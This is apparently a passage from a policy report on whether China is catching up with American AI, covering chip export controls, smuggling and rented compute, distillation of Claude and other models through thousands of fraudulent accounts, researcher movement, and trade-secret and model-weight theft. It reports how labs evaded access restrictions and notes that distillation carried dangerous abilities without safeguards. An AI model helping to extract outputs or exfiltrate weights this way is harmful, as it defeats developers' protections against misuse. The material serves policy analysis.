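Chinese companies can still buy some American chips legally. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections, for China under the first round of controls. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), citing the market researcher IDC, reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI-chip market fell to 34 per cent while Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

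Shares like these count chips rather than computing power, so they make Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million or so. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300 and half the speed of the H100, which dates from 2022. Together, these gaps in number and speed give Nvidia roughly 25 times as much computing power, in line with the 4 per cent that Anthropic cites. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market, but that developers there still trained their strongest models on Nvidia's.

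Chinese chips can still indirectly help a company develop frontier models. The CloudMatrix paper describes running DeepSeek's models on Huawei hardware. A company that serves its customers on Huawei chips can keep its Nvidia chips for training.

Smugglers also supply chips, but nobody knows how many. The biggest case so far concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged one of its co-founders and two other people with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. They say the group set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. In a post on X in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip that American companies may not sell to China, and of using more GB300s in Thailand,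 probably to train its models (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

Renting may have mattered more than smuggling. A Chinese lab could use American chips without importing any by renting time in a data centre abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article on the German news site KIberblick, relays a report by The Information that such chips were crucial to the development of K3. KIberblick calls this a loophole that Washington closed only in November, but in July Kratsios had already called Moonshot's access to chips in Thailand a breach. The two accounts need not conflict, since a lab can rent chips that someone else obtained illegally, but outsiders can't check which description fits Moonshot.

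The November rule will require a licence to send American chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. At that limit, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would take about five months. A run of 4 × 10^25 operations, the guess for o1, would take nearly seven years, using the same middling assumptions about chip speed as the earlier calculation of training costs. A lab could spread a large training run over several data centres, each under the limit, but the slow connections between them would make the run harder.

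### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

If scarcity drives invention, export controls could speed up the followers they are supposed to slow down. DeepSeek is the standard example. The V3 report describes how its engineers overlapped computation with communication so that chips did not sit idle, a sensible priority for a company whose chips had slow connections. They also trained in 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory, and they say nobody had shown before that this works at such a scale. Epoch AI accepts part of this argument, in that a poor lab has more reason to try an unproven method that would save a lot of compute, whereas a rich lab spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run prefers methods it knows.

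Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with ten times the chips, though, and the companies that never ran short of them invented more. American companies could also apply DeepSeek's methods for saving computing power to much bigger clusters once it published them, as in the second row of the table. Scarcity may have taught Chinese engineers to use each chip better, but it has not given them a lead, and Moonshot apparently still needed Nvidia chips abroad for its strongest model.

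A separate version of the argument is about chipmakers. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, points out that Chinese buyers had expressed interest in more than 6 million Nvidia cards, worth nearly $70 billion at list prices. If they can't get these cards, they will buy from Huawei and its domestic rivals, giving those companies the customers that subsidies could not. In one of his scenarios, Chinese companies ship roughly 9 million AI chips in 2030.

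But Huawei is held back more by manufacturing than by a lack of customers. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's partner, TSMC, because the controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese substitutes for those machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate with bigger chips, stacked layers and systems that link 8,192 chips together. Since Nvidia is improving too, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030 in both chip speed and the total compute it produces. The controls may well build up a competitor, but it would arrive too late to matter if the decisive years come before 2028, as Anthropic thinks. Castellano's concern matters more if AI transforms armed forces as slowly as electricity did, which is Ding's comparison.

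### The delays of late 2026

The end of 2026 is close to a natural experiment. The papers and open weights that followers learn from were as available in November as in the summer, but compute abroad was about to become much scarcer. If access to ideas determines how fast followers catch up, that scarcity should have little effect on their progress.

The first reports suggest a slowdown. KIberblick, citing accounts that trace back to Reuters and The Information, writes that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. The company then aimed for the end of the year, and new American restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to compute abroad, which would put the release of Kimi K4 in mid-2027.

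A longer interval between releases matters even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last one, because the lag grows until the next release. Suppose a company is two months behind on each release day. If it releases a model every six months, it is five months behind on average and eight at worst. If it releases one every 12 months, it is eight months behind on average and 14 at worst. For part of the year, the leader would then have the kind of margin that Anthropic hopes for and that made a crash programme worthwhile in the earlier example.

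But these are forecasts by unnamed insiders, and Moonshot's depends on a complete loss of foreign compute, which may not happen. The rule also came too late to explain much of what has already gone wrong. It was due for publication on 19 November, and a model planned for that month would have been nearly finished by then. Z.ai may have had ordinary engineering trouble, or its suppliers abroad may have cut it off in anticipation of the rule.

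The larger difficulty is that American companies tightened their defences against distillation at the same time. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had shut Moonshot out. A slower K4 could therefore mean that Moonshot was short of chips, short of a strong model to learn from, or both. It would still count against the view that public methods are enough to keep followers close, because those methods were still available.

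Comparing companies could help to separate the two causes. A lab that owns its chips would be hurt by losing access to outputs but not by losing rented compute. If such labs keep to their schedules while Moonshot falls behind, compute is the likelier explanation. If all of them slow down together, distillation probably mattered more. When two American companies cut Moonshot off, it reportedly turned to the models of two others, but it has no equally good substitute for Nvidia's chips, which is a small clue that compute matters more.

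## Training on a rival's model outputs

After OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly shut Moonshot out, the company looked for other American models to learn from, so it must have found the outputs of American models useful. American officials credit distillation with most of China's recent progress. If they are right, American companies could widen China's lag of four to eight months by cutting off access to their models, but this would do much less if the lag is that short mostly because of Chinese engineering.

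### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model on all of a larger "teacher" model's predictions. Given the words "The patient has a", a teacher might give "fever" a 60 per cent chance of coming next, "cough" 25 and "fracture" 15. A student trained on all three figures learns more than one trained only on the word "fever". But companies that sell access to a model usually show customers only its text, and Epoch AI notes that people now use "distillation" loosely for training on text alone.

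The follower begins by sending the teacher a large number of prompts, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks and documents to analyse. It keeps the answers and, if it can get it, the teacher's reasoning, which is the text the teacher writes while working out each answer. The reasoning is often more valuable than the answers because it shows the student how to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again.

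The follower then throws out bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest, so that the student learns to write like the teacher. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

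The follower then runs its own reinforcement learning, which the fine-tuning makes more productive. With DeepSeek's GRPO method, a model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong, so a student that has picked up some of its teacher's approach has many more questions to learn from. The teacher can also grade tasks that have no automatic check, such as writing a clear report. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way.

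A follower still has to do a lot of work itself. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, has summarised the training recipes that several labs published. Z.ai put GLM-5 through one stage of fine-tuning and then three of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Moonshot followed a similar pattern with Kimi K2.5. A rival's outputs could have helped with the fine-tuning and the judging, but each company still had to build practice tasks and run the reinforcement learning on its own chips.

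### What carries over to the student

Some of the best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 into smaller Qwen models. It used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word. Epoch AI compares the results, in percentages, on two mathematics tests, of which AIME is the harder, and on GPQA, a test of graduate science.

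| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student lost less than five points on MATH but more than 22 on GPQA. The smallest student still solved most of the MATH problems, but it scored only nine points above guessing on GPQA, where each question has four options. A small model seems able to learn how to work through standard problems, while broad knowledge and harder reasoning need a larger one. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

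For the same reason, the saving in compute depends on the test. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Epoch AI therefore looked for broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. From evidence like this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves several-fold in compute, but the guess is tentative because fewer tokens or parameters don't translate neatly into less compute.

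Even a threefold saving would matter a lot. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier invented example, a threefold saving shortens the follower's lag by just under six months. A follower that now trails by four to eight months would trail by about 10 to 14 without the saving, which is close to the lead Anthropic wants. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because distillation mainly helps with post-training and the formula applies the saving to everything.

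Distillation doesn't reliably transfer safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own experiments, distillation helped a student model towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the training examples contained little about those subjects. The student picked up general reasoning but not Claude's protections against misuse. A follower that wants such protections has to build them itself.

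### What the Americans allege

In February 2026, Anthropic made its first detailed accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies had reached it through intermediaries, in breach of its terms of use. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies partly through data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

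In April the White House accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In June Anthropic warned American lawmakers in a letter that Alibaba's use of Claude would bring Chinese hacking models closer to Mythos and turn American research into a "massive subsidy" for rivals, Lawfare reported. By September Anthropic's counts were much higher.

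| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
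| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, but not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. It says this happened nearly 300,000 times in one ten-day period, though not all of those answers were necessarily saved. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to tidy up text it had already collected. Even if only one exchange in 50 was usable, the companies would have had 3.8 million examples between them, almost five times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

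Anthropic competes with these companies, and the figures are its own count, which outsiders cannot check. But that count would have to be many times too high for the practice to be trivial.

### Did Moonshot train Kimi K3 on Fable 5?

The most serious accusation came on 22 July, when Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

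Moonshot's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, on X. Xian put Fable's release on 1 July and K3's on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

This is a good reason to doubt that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, because pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes much longer than that. It does not rule out that Moonshot used Fable's outputs to finish K3, because fine-tuning on a few billion tokens is a small job by comparison. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was also available before restrictions took effect on 12 June. If Moonshot had collected outputs then, it would have had almost five weeks to use them.

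Treasury Secretary Bessent offered another kind of evidence when he said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately adds to its model's text, and another model trained on enough of that text may reproduce it. Bessent published no data that would let anyone test the claim. Independent analysts have tried something similar by comparing the words that different models overuse. Epoch AI says the results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but it is unsure how much weight to give them. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data.

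In September the American government repeated the accusation against K3 more formally. The NSA, CISA and FBI stated in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train the model, but they did not say how much data, or when.

Anthropic published less about Fable in its own September report. According to the report, most of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus, a line of Claude models that then ranked below Fable. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It describes an attempt on Fable by Z.ai, which gave up and switched to other models. Anthropic may have told the government more than it told the public. On the public evidence, Moonshot very probably trained on Claude's outputs, but nobody has shown that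 K3 owes its strength to Fable.

### Is distillation the core of China's strategy?

The three agencies claimed more broadly that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it is weak evidence of how much their models gained from it.

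Their account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek used "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, before most of the models on the list existed.

| American models on the list | Released | In time for the original V3 and R1? | In time for the R1 update of May 2025? | In time for V3.2 of December 2025? |
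|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, two Gemini 2.5 previews | February to April 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | No | By six days | Yes |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July to September 2025 | No | No | Yes |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI has sold no models under exactly those names.

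The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for several updates, and V3.2 came out after every model in the table. That would explain most of the list, but three of the models appeared in August and September, after the agencies' own end date of mid-2025. No version of R1 fits the last row. Their Moonshot list is also careless, though less seriously, since it includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana", a nickname for the same model.

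The only models remaining on the list for the original R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. The agencies don't list o1, the model whose abilities R1 reproduced. DeepSeek could have learned other things from GPT-4o, and perhaps a classified version of the advisory has better evidence. But the public advisory gives little support to the word "core" in the case of R1, the release that did most to convince people that China was catching up.

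The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At a hypothetical but plausible price of $20 per million tokens of a teacher model's output, 4 billion tokens would cost $80,000. Even 100 billion tokens, Epoch AI's rough figure for what MiniMax may have collected from Claude, would cost only $2 million. The omitted cost is large only if it includes what the American companies spent building the teacher models.

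Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington would like to believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and treats Moonshot's work on coordinating large groups of AI agents as the company's own. He thinks stopping the covert campaigns would be worthwhile but would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He also favours sanctions on labs that commit fraud, so he has no obvious reason to play the problem down.

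Lambert takes a similar view of the technique. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he accepts that some Chinese labs abuse access to American models and wants that stopped, but he objects to the term "distillation attacks" because distillation is an ordinary and necessary tool. In *How distillation is used today*, he writes that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers. A Chinese lab can therefore learn from another Chinese lab's model without using Claude or GPT, so some apparent dependence on American models may already be dependence on Chinese ones.

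The Reuters investigation, published in November, supports each side on some points. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than English and Chinese. But the academic examples mostly involve GPT-4o and similar models, often well after better ones were available, and the researchers published what they did. These examples show that the practice is common, but not that China's strongest models depend on it. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

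The second account is probably closer to the truth. Distillation probably saves Chinese companies months, and Anthropic has strong evidence that they use it heavily. But American developers also distil their rivals' models. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally do this.

### A follower that needs its leader

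If the agencies were right about the "core", Washington would have less reason to fear being overtaken, since a follower that can only copy cannot pull ahead and has to wait for the teacher model's next release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers also worried about this dependence and warned that too much distillation could stifle original work.

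The dependence may not last, though. A leader can close a follower's accounts or withhold its best models. A follower that expects this has reason to find alternatives, most obviously learning from open-weight models and doing its own reinforcement learning. Cutting off access could therefore widen the gap for a while but leave China less reliant on American models afterwards. Critics of chip controls expect them to help Huawei in a similar way.

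The accusation of theft also changes how each government reads the other's progress. Anthropic argues that people who overlook distillation mistake Chinese advances for proof that export controls have failed. In its view, the advances depend heavily on American models, and extracting abilities on this scale takes advanced chips, so the controls are still needed. Someone who thinks the progress is home-grown can conclude from the same advances that the controls don't work. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, a Washington think tank alarmed by the practice, acknowledges that benchmarks cannot separate Chinese engineering from the gains of distillation.

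In China, the accusation looks like an attempt to hold the country back. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called it a "kick away the ladder" tactic, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. If Washington assumes Chinese success is stolen, Chinese companies gain little by behaving well, and each strong model they release can bring another threat of sanctions.

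Fedasiuk's distinction between fraud and distillation could narrow the dispute. Critics of the White House point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs, so calling all distillation theft is legally doubtful as well as provocative. Using fake accounts or stolen payment details, however, is a crime in China too. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

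## Researchers who move and secrets that are stolen

A follower that trains on Claude's answers learns what Claude can do but not how Anthropic built it. People who have worked for a leading company know much about how its models are built, and they can usually take that knowledge to a new job legally. A few have also taken documents. The resulting court cases have strained relations between Washington and Beijing, but they offer little evidence that theft explains the strength of Chinese models.

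### What a researcher carries

Papers mostly report what worked, but a researcher who leaves a leading lab also remembers what failed, which can be worth more to a company short of compute. Suppose a company has ten plausible designs for a model, only one of which will work at full scale, and each test costs $5 million. If it tests them in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average and spend $27.5 million. If a new hire who copied no files remembers that a former employer tried six of the designs and all failed, only four remain, and the average cost falls to $12.5 million.

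Engineers also learn by practice how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and how to notice early that a training run is going wrong. Judgement about which ideas deserve the compute is even harder to write down. Many ideas that look good in a small experiment fail in a large one, and someone who has often watched this happen will guess better.

Some of this knowledge loses its value quickly. In September 2024, a researcher who understood OpenAI's o1 could have saved a rival months of work. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model.

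Epoch AI lists gossip and job changes among the ways that ideas leave the richest labs, and mentions people who moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. But researchers also move to the richest labs, which gain knowledge this way too. Secrets probably spread fastest between American companies. California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, so an OpenAI engineer can take a job at Anthropic without relocating.

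### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's five main technical papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. They could trace the careers of 201 authors with confidence, of whom 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones. Only 49 had ever held a research post in the United States, most for a year or less.

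Only a minority of DeepSeek's staff could have brought American know-how to the company, but they were accomplished. Johnston and Zegart, in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, a 2026 update, counted 80 researchers with some American affiliation, who averaged 4,108 citations each. The median for all DeepSeek's researchers was 681, though a few highly cited researchers can raise an average considerably. Of the contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States also went back.

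These figures don't measure the return rate of Chinese scientists in general, because a survey of people who worked on a Chinese company's papers will include many who came home and miss those who took jobs at Google and stayed. Epoch AI believes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions remain there. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025.

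The United States still keeps most of the Chinese researchers it attracts, but DeepSeek needed few of them. The company's record suggests that China can now train most of the people it needs to stay only a few months behind the United States. The data do not settle whether China could take the lead without more of the researchers who stay in America.

### Limits on movement

Both governments have made it harder for these people to move. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to China's programme for sharing civilian technology with its army. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, although Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B,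 a visa that many foreign engineers use.

The Chinese government worries about AI talent leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports.

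Travel limits on DeepSeek's staff make it harder for American companies to recruit them, while American visa limits may backfire. According to the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston warn that keeping Chinese students out could speed up the training of researchers in China and reduce American influence over them.

### What a thief can take

A company that cannot hire the right people might steal what they know, or the products of their work.

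| Target | What the thief gains | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic secrets | Methods and settings that save experiments | Compute for a training run, and people who can carry it out |
| Model weights | A finished model | Chips to run it |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Plans for processors and the systems that connect them | A factory that can make the chips |

Algorithmic secrets are the hardest to protect because a useful one may be short enough to pass on in a conversation. Weights are much larger, and at one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Sending that out of a building takes just over six hours at a gigabit per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, it takes 26 days, which gives security staff time to notice.

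Stolen weights would temporarily eliminate the follower's lag. The lag would grow again when the leader released its next model, unless the follower could steal that one too. But the follower could still use the stolen model for distillation, and nobody could cut off its access. It could train its own models on the stolen model's full outputs, including the reasoning that American companies hide from their customers.

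Stolen chip designs would help China less than they might help a country with better factories, since Huawei's manufacturing partner lags behind Nvidia's. Software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine is more useful, because a Chinese company could adapt it to the chips it already has.

### The case against Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft involved this third kind of target. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its networking cards and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

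While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could make an AI supercomputer by adapting what Google had built. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks. His lawyers said that the files were personal notes, and The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed them to anyone.

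Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one of each for every category of secret. For the espionage counts, they also had to prove that he intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. They pointed to his application to a talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the "international level" in computing power. They also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

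Ding's espionage conviction lasted less than seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier ruled that the law did not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported, so prosecutors did not have to show that Beijing had given Ding orders. But at a hearing in June, the judge doubted that Ding's conduct in September or October 2023 could prove what he had intended in April, when he finished copying. Chhabria acquitted him of espionage on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

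Ding's seven convictions for theft stand, and each carries a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a year less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Both sides are appealing. In a case outside AI, a judge in Los Angeles sentenced an engineer to 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the Justice Department.

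On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had given it seed money, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The law it used covers foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. It doesn't require a link to a state, so the acquittal did not prevent the sanctions. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in the five. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in reply and said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

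### Other accusations

Most of the other cases have not reached a verdict, and the charges do not involve China. In February 2026 prosecutors accused three Silicon Valley engineers of taking processor-security secrets from Google and other companies and sending confidential data to Iran, among other places. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* says that, after Google caught one of them, she and her husband began photographing computer screens. The charges are theft, conspiracy and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage.

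In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, for allegedly hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room. Officials believe he wanted to record conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He is presumed innocent, and his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Prosecutors do not have to show who the recording was for to convict him of intercepting conversations.

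| Accused | What the accusers say they took or sought | Stage | Link to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google's chip and data-centre designs | Convicted of theft, appeals under way | Judge found it unproven |
| Three Silicon Valley engineers | Secrets about processor security and cryptography | Indicted in February 2026 | Data allegedly sent to Iran, but no espionage charge |
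| OpenAI engineer | Talk in an executive meeting room | Charged in October 2026 | Not part of the charge |
| Former xAI engineer | Secrets about the Grok chatbot | Civil suit filed in August 2025 | None alleged; he had accepted a job at OpenAI |

Prosecutors struggle to win even when the defendant plainly belongs to a state. On 13 July 2026, three days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the Justice Department dropped an economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the department cannot bring the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

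### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No public case shows a state stealing the weights of a leading American model. In the closest known intrusion at OpenAI, which The New York Times reported in 2024, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and read staff discussions of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives thought the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI.

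*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, is the usual yardstick for such risks. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer and describes five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A company can therefore be well protected against criminals and still be exposed to a determined intelligence service. Anthropic limited outgoing traffic from its servers, but acknowledged in its safety policy of May 2025 that its security standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

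*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in 43 sessions of a game in which players run governments and AI companies. This shows what players find tempting when getting caught has no real consequences, and the account relies on the memories of three organisers. But the sessions began in 2020, well before the accusations against Moonshot.

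Prosecutions are a poor measure of how much theft occurs because they mostly involve employees whom companies caught through traces left on their systems. A foreign intelligence service that copied weights over a network might never appear in court. Open-weight models allow a partial check. If Moonshot had published a copy of Claude under its own name, Anthropic could compare the weights with its own, and it has accused Moonshot only of distillation. That does not rule out stolen methods or a stolen model kept for private use.

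On the public record, theft has contributed far less to China's catch-up than papers, distillation or rented chips. No public prosecution or lawsuit shows that stolen secrets closed a gap between models, and DeepSeek's progress came from other sources. The strongest case, Ding's, concerned a start-up that needed investors.

### How theft changes the reading of later advances

Even a theft that achieves little can make a government more suspicious. Suppose a US official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a Chinese company is using stolen American secrets, and that such secrets would raise its chance of releasing a surprisingly strong model from 30 to 60 per cent. If the company then releases one, the official should raise the estimate to 18 per cent. If a theft at another company had already raised the initial estimate to 40 per cent, the same release would raise it to 57 per cent,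 and the official would conclude that the company was probably using stolen secrets.

Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026), a CNN story, loosely classed the American agencies' September accusations as trade-secret theft, although the agencies' advisory was about distillation. A reader could easily take Ding's conviction as support for the charge against Moonshot, though the two cases involved different people, methods and American companies.

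Spying can also steady a rivalry. A government that can see inside its rival's laboratories is less likely to wrongly believe that the rival has made a breakthrough. Karl Mueller's warning about preventive attacks depends on that kind of mistake. Better security would protect valuable secrets, but it would also hide facts that could reassure the rival.

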